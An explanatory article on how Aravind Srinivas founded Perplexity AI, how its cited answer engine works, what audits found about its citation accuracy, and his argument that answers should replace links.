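# Aravind Srinivas on founding Perplexity AI and the case for answer engines

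## How Perplexity was founded, in Srinivas's account

Aravind Srinivas is co-founder and chief executive of Perplexity, a San Francisco company that runs an AI search service. A user types a question, and the service returns a short written answer with numbered links to the web pages it draws on. Srinivas grew up in Chennai, India, studied electrical engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and took a doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. Before Perplexity, he worked in research. In a Fireflies transcript of the podcast *The Aarthi & Sriram Show*, he recalls interning at OpenAI in 2018 and later at DeepMind in London, and spending a period at Google Brain, Google's research group in California. After the doctorate he worked at OpenAI for about a year.

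He left in 2022 to start a company with Denis Yarats, Johnny Ho and Andy Konwinski. Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, describes Yarats as a former AI researcher at Facebook, Ho as a former engineer at the question-and-answer site Quora, and Konwinski as a co-founder of the data company Databricks. Srinivas told a Stanford audience that he and Yarats knew each other because they had written up the same research idea a day apart (McDowell, 2025). In several accounts Srinivas mentions only Yarats and Ho, but Fortune (2023) lists all four men as founders.

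A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text that replies to a prompt one fragment at a time, choosing each as a likely continuation of what came before. Nothing in this process checks whether the reply is true, so an LLM can produce a statement that is false, or that no source supports, in the same confident tone as a correct one. Researchers call this a hallucination. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a partial remedy in which software first fetches documents relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt, so that the model can base its answer on them. SQL, a much older technology, is the standard language for querying databases that store information in tables. An SQL query gets an exact answer, but whoever writes it has to know both SQL and how the tables are laid out. A text-to-SQL program translates an ordinary question into such a query.

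### From Copilot to databases

Srinivas has told the founding story many times since early 2023, and his accounts differ in places. In the fullest, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Aravind Srinivas*, an interview from 2024, he says that he, Yarats and Ho simply wanted to build products with LLMs, at a time when it was unclear whether the value would lie in the models or in the products built on them. GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code while a programmer types, persuaded him that the moment had come. People around him used it and paid for it. As he saw it, AI had been a small part of something bigger in earlier AI companies, whereas in Copilot it was the product. He gave much the same reason closer to the event in The Cognitive Revolution's *In Search of Truth w/ Aravind Srinivas of Perplexity AI*, a podcast from around February 2023, where he names Copilot together with Jasper,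 a commercial writing tool, and DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator.

At a Y Combinator event in June 2025, which The Singju Post transcribed, Srinivas said the founders started the company without a clear idea of what to build, the opposite of what Y Combinator, a well-known investor in start-ups, usually advises. He recalled, according to Bretous in *Perplexity CEO Aravind Srinivas Talks Future of Information Seeking*, that his first two backers offered him one or two million dollars so that he could "play around and tinker".

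Srinivas had a test for ideas, which he calls being "AI-complete". Computer scientists normally use the phrase for problems as hard as AI itself, but he uses it for products that improve with general progress in AI and whose use yields data that improves the AI. He thought that only web search and self-driving cars passed. A click on a search result is evidence that the page was useful, and a driver who grabs the wheel shows where the software went wrong. He told Fridman that he took the test from Google co-founder Larry Page, but in a February 2025 interview with Y Combinator, transcribed in Ochtarcus' *How To Build The Future*, he traced it to a conversation with Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI.

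Perplexity met only half the test in its first months. Unlike someone who clicks a link, someone who reads an answer and leaves gives no sign of whether it was good. Srinivas acknowledged this to The Cognitive Revolution, saying that about one user in ten gave feedback and that the company had not yet found a way to get it from ordinary use.

The first idea Srinivas pitched was search through glasses. The wearer would look at something and get results without typing, making Google's search box irrelevant. He pitched it to Elad Gil, who became the company's first investor. In Srinivas's 2023 account, Gil called it a bad idea for the time and told him to wait. In his 2024 account, Gil said the plan needed far more money and people than the founders had, and advised them to find a narrow edge they could exploit immediately and work toward the larger plan later.

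The founders chose to start with databases, which people who didn't know SQL could not search. It is not clear whose idea this was. Srinivas told Fridman that the founders worked it out after Gil's advice. In *How Perplexity.ai Is Pioneering The Future Of Search*, a Foundation Capital interview from when the company was months old, he says that Gil proposed text-to-SQL and that the goal was an assistant for data analysts. The earlier account is probably more accurate, because it is more specific and he gave it closer to the events. It also explains why the company began by pursuing business customers, a stage Srinivas left out when he spoke to Fridman.

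The companies Srinivas approached said their own engineers could do the job. He asked Crunchbase, which compiles information on start-ups, for data to use in a demonstration, but it refused. The market was also difficult because large firms already depended on suppliers such as Snowflake or Databricks, small ones managed with spreadsheets, and each company stored its data in its own way. So the founders turned to Twitter. Srinivas liked the site but thought its search was poor, and he wanted to use language models to rebuild Graph Search, an old Facebook feature he had been fond of.

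### How the Twitter search worked

The founders called the tool Bird SQL. One of the questions Srinivas uses to explain it is "Who is Lex Fridman following that Elon Musk is also following?" Twitter had both men's follow lists, but users could not search for the accounts that appeared on both. Suppose the lists are stored in a table called "follows", where each row records one account following another. The query below, which uses invented table and column names, would answer the question.

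```sql
SELECT a.followed
FROM follows AS a
JOIN follows AS b ON a.followed = b.followed
WHERE a.follower = 'lexfridman'
  AND b.follower = 'elonmusk';
```

The query reads the same table twice, as "a" and as "b". The last two lines restrict "a" to accounts that Fridman follows and "b" to accounts that Musk follows. The JOIN line keeps only the accounts in both, and SELECT returns them. Anyone who knows SQL can write this in a minute, but getting a program to write it reliably from the English question was hard.

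For this the founders used Codex, an OpenAI model trained mainly on computer code. Srinivas compares the experience to programming a computer with very little memory, and a good deal of the work had to happen by hand. Putting together his descriptions and the launch announcement, the process ran as follows:

1. The founders wrote a stock of templates, each pairing a type of question with the SQL that answers it. They were learning SQL as they went.
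2. When a user asked something, the system looked up the templates most similar to the question. This is RAG, with sample queries in the place of documents.
3. It put those samples into the prompt along with the new question, and Codex wrote a new query on their pattern.
4. The software checked the query and ran it against the database. If an error came back, it tried again.
5. The site displayed the matching records, together with the SQL, which the user could inspect and change.

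The last step was a selling point. Presenting the tool on the programmers' forum Hacker News in *Show HN*, andyk (2022), apparently Konwinski, wrote that an LLM's output is notoriously hard to explain, but a user who doubts a result from Bird SQL can look at the query that produced it. Letting people check the machine's work was thus a concern in the database product too, where they would check code instead of a source.

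Outside research gives a rough idea of why the templates and retries were necessary. Trummer's *CodexDB* describes a different system for querying databases with Codex and reports that an early prototype produced correct code for up to 81% of the questions in WikiSQL, a standard benchmark. That was a good result for a research prototype, but a public search tool that fails about one time in five is not much use. WikiSQL questions also concern a single table and need no joins, so the Fridman and Musk question is harder than any of them.

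Srinivas had picked SQL over a general programming language such as Python because he expected the model to make fewer mistakes. SQL queries consist of a small set of stock phrases, so the model has fewer plausible ways to continue at each point. In his terms, the output has lower entropy. "That insight turned out to be wrong," he told Fridman, without explaining why. The interview that Ochtarcus transcribed suggests part of the reason. Before anyone can search tables, someone must put every source into them, whether it is Twitter, GitHub or LinkedIn. The alternative is to leave the text as it is and have the model interpret it when a user asks a question, an approach that covers the whole web and improves as models do. This is a good reason to give up on databases, as the founders did, but it has little bearing on the choice between SQL and Python, so it remains unclear which mistake he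 meant.

### The academic accounts

To fill the tables, the founders needed tweets in bulk. Twitter then gave academic researchers access to its API, which lets programs fetch data from the site. Srinivas told Fridman that the founders created many academic accounts, which he called fake, using generated phone numbers and research proposals written by GPT. They focused on well-known people because they expected most searches to be about such people.

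404 Media's *Perplexity's Origin Story* picked up the remark in 2024. By then critics were accusing Perplexity of ignoring long-held standards on what a company may scrape, failing to credit its sources properly and lying about it. 404 Media argued that nobody should be surprised by such conduct, given how the company had started. In early 2025 Srinivas told Y Combinator that academic access had been "allowed, legal". That may fairly describe Twitter's program, but it does not answer the criticism. Twitter was willing to admit researchers, but this does not imply that it would have admitted a start-up with made-up research projects. If the founders had thought it would, they would hardly have needed the proposals.

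Srinivas says the scraping took place before Elon Musk took over Twitter in October 2022, so the founders had their data, and probably a working demonstration, some time before the public saw anything. They used the demonstration to win over investors and recruits.

### The health insurance question

Srinivas's accounts differ most about the general question-answering tool that became Perplexity, but they start the same way. In the fall of 2022 the company hired its first employee, who wanted health insurance, a subject Srinivas knew nothing about. He searched Google and found little help, because insurers bid heavily for those searches and their links filled the results.

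Srinivas's account of what happened next varies between interviews. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that the founders had connected a bot in Slack, the office messaging program, to GPT-3.5, one of OpenAI's language models. The bot answered the insurance questions, but they could not tell whether the answers were right, and some were wrong. In this version, the idea for citations came from that problem. He and Yarats remembered the rule from academic writing that every sentence needs a source, and wondered what would happen if they applied it to the bot.

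Kahn (2025), in *How Aravind Srinivas turned Perplexity AI into an $18 billion would-be Google*, gives a different account. The founders already had a prototype that used an LLM to summarize several websites when Srinivas, annoyed with Google, tried it on the insurance problem. It answered "really well". In this version, that success gave the company its mission.

Srinivas did not reconcile the two accounts in either interview, though both could be true if the plain bot failed and then did well once the founders added web pages and sources. He has also given other origins. He told Fridman that the founders built a general question-answering bot because they did not know SQL very well and needed the help. He described to Y Combinator a prototype built in a single weekend, and said he already knew of two similar OpenAI projects, WebGPT, which OpenAI researchers had published, and an internal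 bot called TruthBot. He recalled the bot searching the web and answering with sources.

This last account is the most informative, since it shows that the founders did not have to invent the cited answer to solve their insurance problem. Their main contribution was speed, which they achieved by simplifying. The OpenAI system chose which links to open and scrolled through the pages, which took a long time. The Perplexity prototype always took the top few results from an existing search engine, used only the short extracts the engine had already stored, pasted them all into the prompt and asked for a summary with academic-style references. Srinivas calls this the "dumb approach" and credits timing for its success. A year earlier, he says, models followed instructions too poorly for it to work. The insurance story may well be true, but it explains why the founders wanted such a tool better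 than it explains where the design came from.

### Launch and the first weeks

The founders first tried the tool as a bot on the chat service Discord, where, according to Srinivas, people kept using it after the first day. They released it on the web as Perplexity Ask on December 7, 2022, a week after ChatGPT, which could not search the web at that point. The first version took about seven seconds per question because it displayed nothing until the whole answer was ready. To shorten the wait, the founders told the model to write only about five sentences. Users could not ask follow-up questions. In *Perplexity Ask*, Pappas (2022) wrote on December 20 that the tool had already replaced Google as his first choice, though he noted that its accuracy depended on the search results and on the model.

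Posts from the time show that Perplexity released its web search product before Bird SQL, its Twitter search, although Contrary Research calls Bird SQL the company's first product. Srinivas told Fridman only that the two releases were a week apart. Jack Dorsey, the co-founder of Twitter, shared the Bird SQL announcement by Perplexity AI (2022) on December 15, eight days after the web launch. The Hacker News post by andyk mentions Ask Perplexity as a site that readers could already visit, and Analytics India Magazine introduced Bird SQL as an update from a company it knew for web search. The confusion presumably arose because the founders had built the Twitter search before the web product.

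Contrary Research also says the company switched to web search after Twitter announced in February 2023 that it would end free access to its API. That cannot be right as stated, because the web product was already two months old. Srinivas's explanation fits the dates better. He says he expected Musk to restrict access and knew the Twitter search could not last.

Much of the early attention came from people looking themselves up. Srinivas recalls that it began with an academic who searched her own name and found a biography in the past tense, because the model had confused her with a namesake who had died. Others typed in their Twitter handles. Bird SQL covered only part of Twitter, so the founders sent any handle missing from its database to the web search, which pulled up a few of the person's tweets and summarized them, with some made-up details. People were spooked or amused, and they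 posted screenshots. The hallucinations were part of the fun, even though the product promised answers that users could check. In the Foundation Capital interview, Srinivas gave more of the credit to Dorsey's post, which sent a surge of visitors to Bird SQL. Both explanations could be true, and no traffic figures from those weeks are at hand to compare them.

Srinivas realized that people would search for themselves once for fun, and he expected usage to die away. Instead, people kept using the site over Christmas, when, he told Fridman, they had families to be with and no need for an unknown start-up with an obscure name. In June 2025 he said the turning point was New Year's Eve and cited close to 700,000 queries, but he didn't make clear whether he meant that day alone.

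The conversational version followed in January 2023. Srinivas said a few weeks later that users had been asking for a chatbot and that he had resisted, because he thought the only reason to chat with a search engine was to ask a follow-up question. The founders therefore added related questions beneath each answer, saw that many people clicked on them, and then let users type their own follow-ups. *Perplexity AI Challenges ChatGPT and Google With New Conversational Search Engine* (2023), a news report of January 23, described the result and noted a warning on the site that answers might be wrong. Perplexity was already calling itself an "answer engine". According to Srinivas, follow-up questions doubled the time people spent on the site, which convinced him to keep the product rather than abandon it for business software.

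Srinivas was still considering business software at this point, which shows how open the plan was. When Fridman asked about the early steps into web search, Srinivas said the founders had felt they had nothing to lose. They thought people would enjoy the product, and perhaps some companies would ask for a version that searched their internal data. "That was the extent of our ambition," he said, and he called the way companies find their direction "almost accidental". People asked him what the company's mission was, but he had none until he and his co-founders wrote one after the launch.

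He had wanted to rival Google since the pitch about the glasses, but he did not yet have the argument he later became known for, that people who get answers stop clicking on links and that Google cannot easily switch to answers because its advertising depends on those clicks. "We were not thinking about that," he told The Cognitive Revolution in early 2023. Two years later, in the interview that Ochtarcus transcribed, he again said that the founders saw this only after they had launched. Srinivas therefore worked out at least part of the case against links from a product that people were already using.

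## What an answer engine is, and how reliable its citations are

A search engine returns a list of pages that may contain what the user wants to know. In the Foundation Capital interview, Srinivas explained that an answer engine returns the answer itself. He said Google had been moving in this direction since about 2020 by extracting text from pages, whereas Perplexity was after harder questions, whose answers have to be pieced together from several pages. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he added that sources must back every answer, a condition his argument depends on. An answer engine in his sense writes a reply from pages it has just retrieved and cites them.

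Citations set Perplexity apart from ChatGPT in late 2022. Kahn explains that ChatGPT could not name a source then because it answered only from its training data. The big chatbots now search the web too, so that difference has faded, but Srinivas told Kahn that the two products still differ in purpose. He considers hallucination a bug for Perplexity, but says that for OpenAI "hallucination is a feature", because ChatGPT has to write poems and think up marketing ideas, which takes some invention.

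He also claims that Perplexity is stricter than ordinary RAG, which leaves the model free to add things it learned in training. Suppose someone asks when a small museum closes, and the retrieved pages give only the opening time. An ordinary RAG system might supply a plausible closing time. Srinivas's rule is that the model may write only what the software retrieved, and when the sources are too thin, it should reply that it cannot give a good answer. He told Fridman that the rule is not foolproof.

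True Knowledge, a company in Cambridge, England, began testing a product it called an answer engine in November 2007. The host of Srinivas's Stanford talk, which McDowell published, was therefore wrong to introduce Perplexity as the world's first. True Knowledge's system drew inferences from a database of separate facts, which held some 280 million by 2010. Amazon later bought the company and used its technology in Alexa. Cited answers also predate Perplexity. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) lists several research systems from 2021 and 2022 that gave references for their answers, including WebGPT, which Srinivas knew from OpenAI.

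Perplexity helped bring to the public the combination of a language model, ordinary web pages and footnotes. Nobody had to enter facts into a database first, a requirement that had also been the founders' obstacle with Bird SQL. But the combination added a new kind of error to the wrong facts that True Knowledge could store, because a language model can misreport a page that is correct.

### The rule from academic writing

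Srinivas says older colleagues taught him the citation rule when he wrote his first paper. Every sentence needs either a reference to peer-reviewed work or an experimental result in the paper itself, and anything else is opinion. When he and Yarats thought of applying this to their bot, he told Fridman, they realized that Wikipedia works the same way. Someone who adds a claim to an article must supply a source, and the source has to be "notable". (Wikipedia's own word for this is "reliable". Notability is its test of whether a subject deserves an article.)

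Comparing Perplexity's citations to those in academic papers and Wikipedia makes them seem somewhat more reliable than they are. A scholar has normally read the papers he cites, and reviewers who know the field can object before his own paper is published. Wikipedia's editors can remove each other's additions, but nobody checks a Perplexity answer before the user sees it. The web also has no equivalent of peer review, so software has to estimate which pages deserve trust. Srinivas partly acknowledges this in the McDowell recording, where he says that each source should have some "domain authority or trust score".

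The rule forces people to say things they can attribute to someone else, and how much that is worth depends on who the source is. Srinivas overstated its effect when he told Fridman that it forces people to say only things that are right.

### From question to footnotes

In May 2025, BBC journalists asked Perplexity "Why did Birmingham bin men go on strike?", a question about refuse collectors in the English city. A year earlier, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Srinivas had described how the system would handle such a question.

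Before anyone asks a question, a crawler called PerplexityBot visits web pages and copies them. The company has to choose which sites it visits and how often it returns. Frequent visits matter for a topic like a strike, where the news changes from week to week. The crawler loads each page much as a browser would, because many sites assemble their text only when the page loads. Srinivas said it must also respect robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists what crawlers may not fetch. Other software then extracts the useful text from the copies and builds an index. Srinivas told Foundation Capital that Perplexity began building its own index only as it grew.

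When the question arrives, the system ranks the pages in the index. One method is BM25, an old formula that scores a page by the query words it contains. A rare word such as "Birmingham" counts for more than a common one such as "go", and each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. Another method uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Embeddings can connect the question to an article about a walkout by refuse workers, even though the two share hardly any words.

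Srinivas did not trust embeddings alone, because a single list of numbers cannot easily capture everything about a page, and it is unclear whether the list should represent the person, the event or the broader meaning. He said in 2024 that BM25 still beat most embeddings at ranking. Perplexity therefore combined BM25 with embeddings and added signals of authority and freshness, with weights that depend on the type of question. The authority signals resemble PageRank, Google's original method of judging pages by the links to them. In the Foundation Capital interview, he called the result a "trust map", on which *The New York Times* generally ranks above a Substack post.

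The system then picks the relevant paragraphs from the best pages. Srinivas says a language model makes this easier because it can find the right link even in ninth or tenth place, while people get annoyed when it is not among the first three or four. Finally, the model receives the question, the paragraphs and an instruction to write a concise answer with a footnote for every sentence. Paying users could choose among models including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3, and Sonar, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that Perplexity had trained further in summarizing and citing.

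As Srinivas describes it, the strict rule is an instruction that the model usually follows. He mentions no later step that compares each finished sentence with its source. Bird SQL was easier to check in this respect because the database returned an error when a query was malformed, whereas a sentence that goes beyond its source produces no error message.

### Four ways to go wrong

Srinivas gave Fridman four ways in which a hallucination can still get through:

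1. The model has everything it needs but misunderstands the question or the paragraphs.
2. The system finds the right pages, but its stored extracts are out of date, too thin or in conflict with each other.
3. The system passes on too much text, and irrelevant detail confuses the model.
4. The system retrieves the wrong pages altogether. A good model should then reply that it lacks the information.

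The remedies pull against each other. Longer extracts cure thin ones and make it likelier that irrelevant detail gets in.

The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, compiled with the BBC, catalogues errors by AI assistants. When asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Perplexity answered 25 years. The Lithuanian journalist who checked the answer suspected it came from a source that described him as having ruled for 25 years, four of them as prime minister, which Perplexity seems to have misread. In another case, a Georgian broadcaster asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Perplexity found nothing about it on the Georgian site 1tv.ge and answered that, according to 1tv.ge, he had not. In this situation, Srinivas wants the model to respond that its sources are insufficient.

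The four failures Srinivas lists are all failures to find a good source or use it correctly. He omits the case in which the system finds a page, reads it correctly, and cites it properly, but the page itself is wrong. The only protection he describes against a bad source is the ranking.

### Measuring citations

A citation shows where a claim is supposed to come from, but the cited page may not support the claim, and even if it does, the claim may be false. Liu and colleagues proposed two measures of support. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

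Suppose an answer makes five statements and has eight citations. If the citations fully support four of the statements, its recall is 4/5, or 80%. If six of the citations support their statements, its precision is 6/8, or 75%. An engine needs both high recall and high precision. Attaching every page on the web to every sentence would give it excellent recall but terrible precision, while its precision would be perfect and its recall poor if it cited one sentence correctly and left the rest uncited. A citation that supports only part of a statement counts toward precision if the statement's citations together fully support it and none does so alone.

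Liu and colleagues point out that neither number measures whether an answer is true. If a newspaper gives the wrong date for the start of a strike, and the answer repeats that date and cites the newspaper, both scores rise.

"Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines" tested Perplexity, Microsoft's Bing Chat, NeevaAI and YouChat in February and March 2023, with 1,450 queries to each. The queries included old Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay topics from an Oxford entrance exam, and 34 paid annotators compared the answers with the cited pages. Citations fully supported 68.7% of Perplexity's sentences, the highest share of the four engines, whose average was 51.5%. But only 72.7% of Perplexity's citations supported the sentences they were attached to, compared with 89.5% of Bing Chat's. The annotators still rated Perplexity's answers 4.56 out of 5 for usefulness.

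These results fit badly with the strict rule. A system that wrote only what it had retrieved, and cited it correctly, would have a recall near 100% and would often decline to answer. Perplexity declined fewer than one query in 200. Srinivas didn't state the strict rule until 2024, and Perplexity may have applied it more loosely before then, but the company had intended from the start to give a source for every sentence. Liu told Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI that nobody could easily see how much of an answer came from the search results and how much the model had made up.

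Citation precision may conflict with Perplexity's purpose. The engines with higher precision tended to give less useful answers, apparently because they copied from their sources, and a copied sentence is easy to support even when it doesn't answer the question. Perplexity's wording differed most from its sources. A correlation across four engines is weak evidence, but the explanation is plausible, and it suggests that the synthesis Srinivas wants is the hardest kind of writing to support with citations.

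### Tests on news

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran a narrower test, described in CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025). It gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. Perplexity answered 37% of its 200 queries incorrectly, while the eight tools together got more than 60% wrong. The paid version, Perplexity Pro, gave more correct answers than the free one but also more incorrect ones, because it declined to answer less often.

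Few people use Perplexity to identify a paragraph they already have, and the researchers ran each query only once. They chose excerpts that Google could find within its first three results, so Perplexity's failures on them don't show that search engines do better in general. Some of the publishers blocked Perplexity's crawler. The researchers expected it to decline to answer in those cases, as Srinivas's rule would also require.

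The largest test, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), is closer to ordinary use. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and judged the answers. Of Perplexity's 681 answers, 30% had at least one significant problem, the lowest share of the four. Significant sourcing problems affected 15% of Perplexity's answers, the same share as Copilot's, compared with 24% of ChatGPT's and 72% of Gemini's.

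All four assistants had significant accuracy problems in 18 to 22% of their answers, although Srinivas's contrast between a feature and a bug implies that Perplexity should have been more accurate than the others. By mid-2025, Perplexity's specialization seems to have given it better citations than some rivals, but not noticeably more accurate news answers.

The Birmingham question, one of the BBC's additional questions, also comes from this study. Under the heading "Key Quotes", Perplexity's answer attributed a statement to the city council that appears in none of the cited articles and that the BBC could not find anywhere else. It also changed a union leader's statement that members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts" to "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions", still in quotation marks. The footnote led to the right article, and the sentence would have been a fair paraphrase, so a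 reader would have had to compare the wording to notice the change. Kahn reports that a News Corp lawsuit against Perplexity also alleges false attribution.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. Its journalists found significant problems in 51% of the four assistants' answers in that round and 37% in the second. Perplexity's sourcing improved, but its accuracy did not. This is limited evidence that its accuracy stagnated, because the BBC used Perplexity Pro in the first round and the free version in the second, and the second round had only 237 answers for all four assistants, or about 60 each.

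The study has other limits. The journalists asked the assistants to use reporting from the journalists' own broadcasters where possible. Broadcasters also have a stake in how AI companies treat their work, although the evaluators did not know which assistant had written an answer. The results cover only news, and the companies have since changed their products.

### The audits of 2026

More recent figures come from a weaker source, an anonymous blog about AI failures. According to The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026), a group called Haus Research checked 1,826 Perplexity citations for claims about 210 technology companies. The group found that 34.7% led to pages that didn't open or that contained none of the figures cited. Questions about who runs a company had the lowest pass rate, 44.3%.

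The two tests are not comparable, so this result does not show whether citations have become more reliable since 2023. Facts about technology companies go out of date quickly, and a page that an auditor cannot open may have worked when Perplexity's crawler copied it. Counting such pages together with those that lack the figures makes it impossible to tell how often the model misreported a source.

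The other audit that the blog describes may be more worrying. Trellner Research traced 215,128 machine-made pages about the "best software", aimed at AI engines, to three linked websites. The network had become the third-largest source of evidence behind Perplexity's product recommendations. If that is right, it is a large-scale example of the failure missing from Srinivas's list. An answer that faithfully reproduced such a page could score full marks for recall and precision while passing on an advertisement.

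Broader tests from 2026 gave mixed results. Cawley (2026), in *Study*, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity got shopping questions wrong 86% of the time, but this is a combined figure, so readers can infer little from it about any one of them. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, described a test by the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. They based their queries on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The result is about chatbots in general, but the test compared them with search engines, which the citation audits did not do. An answer engine with many bad citations could still mislead people less often than a page of search results does.

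### The bet on fewer mistakes

When Perplexity launched, Srinivas told Fridman, there was a debate about whether to keep ordinary links beside the answer in case it was wrong. He has never claimed that the product was already reliable enough, but he preferred to bet that it would improve. He expected models to get smarter and cheaper, the index to get fresher, and hallucinations to "drop exponentially". Some would always remain, but they would be increasingly hard to come across.

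During a talk at Stanford, the host asked Srinivas whether Perplexity was ever wrong. "More than you think," he replied. He later spoke of "a lot of mistakes we still make on a daily basis" and expected their rate to fall from one in ten or one in a hundred to one in a thousand or one in ten thousand. McDowell published the talk in June 2025, but it was probably recorded some months earlier.

He gave no date for this and did not specify what he was counting. The unit matters because, if one statement in a hundred is wrong and errors occur independently, about one in 20 five-statement answers contains a mistake. "Exponentially" could also describe slow progress, such as an error rate that shrinks by 5% a year.

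No series of comparable tests shows how error rates have changed over time. Liu and colleagues counted unsupported sentences, the Tow Center counted misidentified articles, the EBU counted answers that could mislead a reader, and Haus Research counted missing figures and dead links, so their results cannot be combined into a trend. Still, a fall to one mistake in a thousand should have shown up in almost any test, and it had not by mid-2025. There is too little evidence on Perplexity itself to say whether it has reached that rate in 2026, and today's models are much stronger than those the EBU tested.

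Better models should help most by misreading sources less often and by declining to answer when the retrieved pages are useless. They help less when the index is out of date, and they don't stop anyone from publishing 200,000 pages written to be cited, which has become cheaper for the same reason that answers have. Srinivas seemed aware of part of this in 2024, when he told Fridman that a smarter model alone would not solve the problem and that much of the work was in the search and the sources.

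## The argument that answers should replace links

Even a perfectly accurate answer engine could be a poor replacement for a search engine if people want links for other reasons, or if answers ruin the sites they draw on. Srinivas has never laid out his case as a single argument, but his interviews contain four claims that fit together:

1. People who ask a question want an answer, so links should lose the main place on the page.
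2. Google can't easily follow, because its income depends on clicks.
3. Advertisers must not influence answers.
4. Nobody owns facts, and an answer engine can pay publishers by sharing its revenue.

### Moving the links aside

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Srinivas said that a start-up could not beat Google by building a slightly different list of links, even one with more privacy or no ads, because Google had been perfecting that product for 20 years. He saw an opening in the page's layout and wanted to put the answer in the most prominent spot, where the links were.

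He also wants to spare people effort. His mother, whose English is not very good, sometimes tells him that Perplexity's answer is irrelevant. His first instinct is to blame the way she typed the question, but he then decides the product should have understood her anyway. He takes from Larry Page the rule that the user is never wrong, and concludes that a better product lets people be lazier. A list of links does badly by that standard because it leaves the reading and comparing to the user.

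In the early debate about keeping links beside the answer, one argument for keeping them was the risk of errors. Another was that users sometimes want to explore, and an answer is the wrong format for that. Srinivas replied that those users could still go to Google. He said much the same about people who want a particular site, for example to book a flight or pay a credit card bill.

This large concession limits the claim to questions that have an answer, and he doesn't estimate how many searches those are. It also leaves a difficult case in between, questions on which sources disagree. A list of links at least shows that there are several sources, while a single answer blends them, so a reader can't easily see which views it omitted.

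Srinivas's partial reply is that the journey begins with the answer, because the related questions below it lead the user further. But the same system writes the answer and the questions, so the questions are a poor guide to what the answer missed. The footnotes are a better guide, though Perplexity did not always encourage people to use them. According to The New York Times' *Complaint* (2025), filed on December 5, the company was still inviting users to "Skip the links" in August 2024.

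### What an answer costs Google

Srinivas brings up Google's incentives to explain why the dominant search company had left room for a start-up, but they don't show that answers are better for anyone.

Google sells most of its search ads by auction. Advertisers bid on the words that people search for, and they pay when someone clicks. Because Google also tells them which visits came from their ads, they can work out what a click is worth. If an insurer earns $400 from each new customer and one click in 20 brings in a customer, it can afford to pay up to $20 a click. Its competitors make the same calculation and drive up the price. Google's income from a given kind of search is therefore roughly:

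searches × ad clicks per search × price per click

A good answer at the top of the page reduces the share of searches that lead to an ad click. If half the people who would have clicked on an ad read the answer and leave instead, Google loses half its income from those searches unless the price per click or the number of searches goes up.

Srinivas likes to quote Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon: "Your margin is my opportunity." He told Fridman that Google had the engineers to build a cloud computing business before Amazon did, but little reason to, because cloud computing was less profitable than advertising. For Amazon, which was losing money on retail, cloud computing offered better margins. Similarly, Perplexity could live on a business that Google would see as a sacrifice of profit. Srinivas accepted that Perplexity might never be as profitable as Google. He added that writing an answer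 to every query would cost Google a great deal because it handles so many.

Google has nevertheless introduced answers. AI Overviews puts a summary with citations above the links, and AI Mode, which Google announced for American users in May 2025, works much like Perplexity. Srinivas told Kahn that he had expected Google to copy Perplexity from the start. Kahn attributes the delay to Google's search revenue, which was $198 billion a year, or 57% of the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet.

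Google said in July 2025 that AI Overviews reached more than two billion people a month. An analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence told Kahn that growth in clicks had slowed from high single digits to 2% in early 2025, but that ad prices were strong and revenue had not suffered. Alphabet then reported search revenue of $56.6 billion for the third quarter of 2025, about 15% more than a year earlier. Answers may have reduced clicks on some searches, but higher ad prices or additional searches more than offset any loss.

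Srinivas probably overstated Google's sacrifice. Many questions attract few advertisers, so Google loses little by answering them. In court, Perplexity has used the example "How many bedrooms are in the White House?", which has little value as a keyword. For shopping questions, an analyst at Gartner told Kahn that an answer leading directly to a purchase could earn far more than ten links. The point about cost has also weakened. In the talk that McDowell published, Srinivas said the price of using a model was halving every four months. At that rate it falls by a factor of 64 in two years, for Google as well as for Perplexity.

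Srinivas's account still plausibly explains why Google delayed and then moved cautiously, putting summaries above the links and a fuller answer engine in a separate mode. The delay gave Perplexity a head start of a year or two, but by late 2025 Google had both AI answers and growing search revenue.

### Ads under the answer

Srinivas was open to advertising when he spoke to Fridman in 2024, as long as users did not lose trust in the product. He admired Netflix's mix of subscriptions and ads, and Instagram's ads, which he found so relevant that they hardly seemed like ads.

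Srinivas explained how this might work in his Stanford talk, which probably dates from the week of November 18, 2024, because he mentions that Perplexity had released its shopping feature "on Monday". The company had just announced its first ads. He complained that Google's users look for links and its advertisers buy links, so money can change the order of the links users see. Perplexity would let a brand sponsor a suggested question below the answer, but would give it no say in any answer.

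Srinivas gave the example of a user looking for tennis shoes, who might see a sponsored question about what makes Adidas better than Nike for tennis. A student in the audience objected that this would still affect the view users got. Srinivas replied that users could ignore the question, and that if they clicked on it, Adidas would have no influence on the answer.

The student had a point. The question asks only for Adidas's advantages, so even an accurate answer will favor Adidas. A brand that can choose the question can benefit without influencing how it is answered.

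Srinivas acknowledged that the format also had commercial problems. Brands were nervous about answers they couldn't control, and because the ads did not necessarily send them many visitors, it was unclear what they got for their money. In February 2026 Perplexity gave up advertising and turned to subscriptions, saying that it wanted to preserve users' trust. Srinivas had set the same condition in 2024, but he thought then that sponsored questions met it. The weak returns may have made the decision easier.

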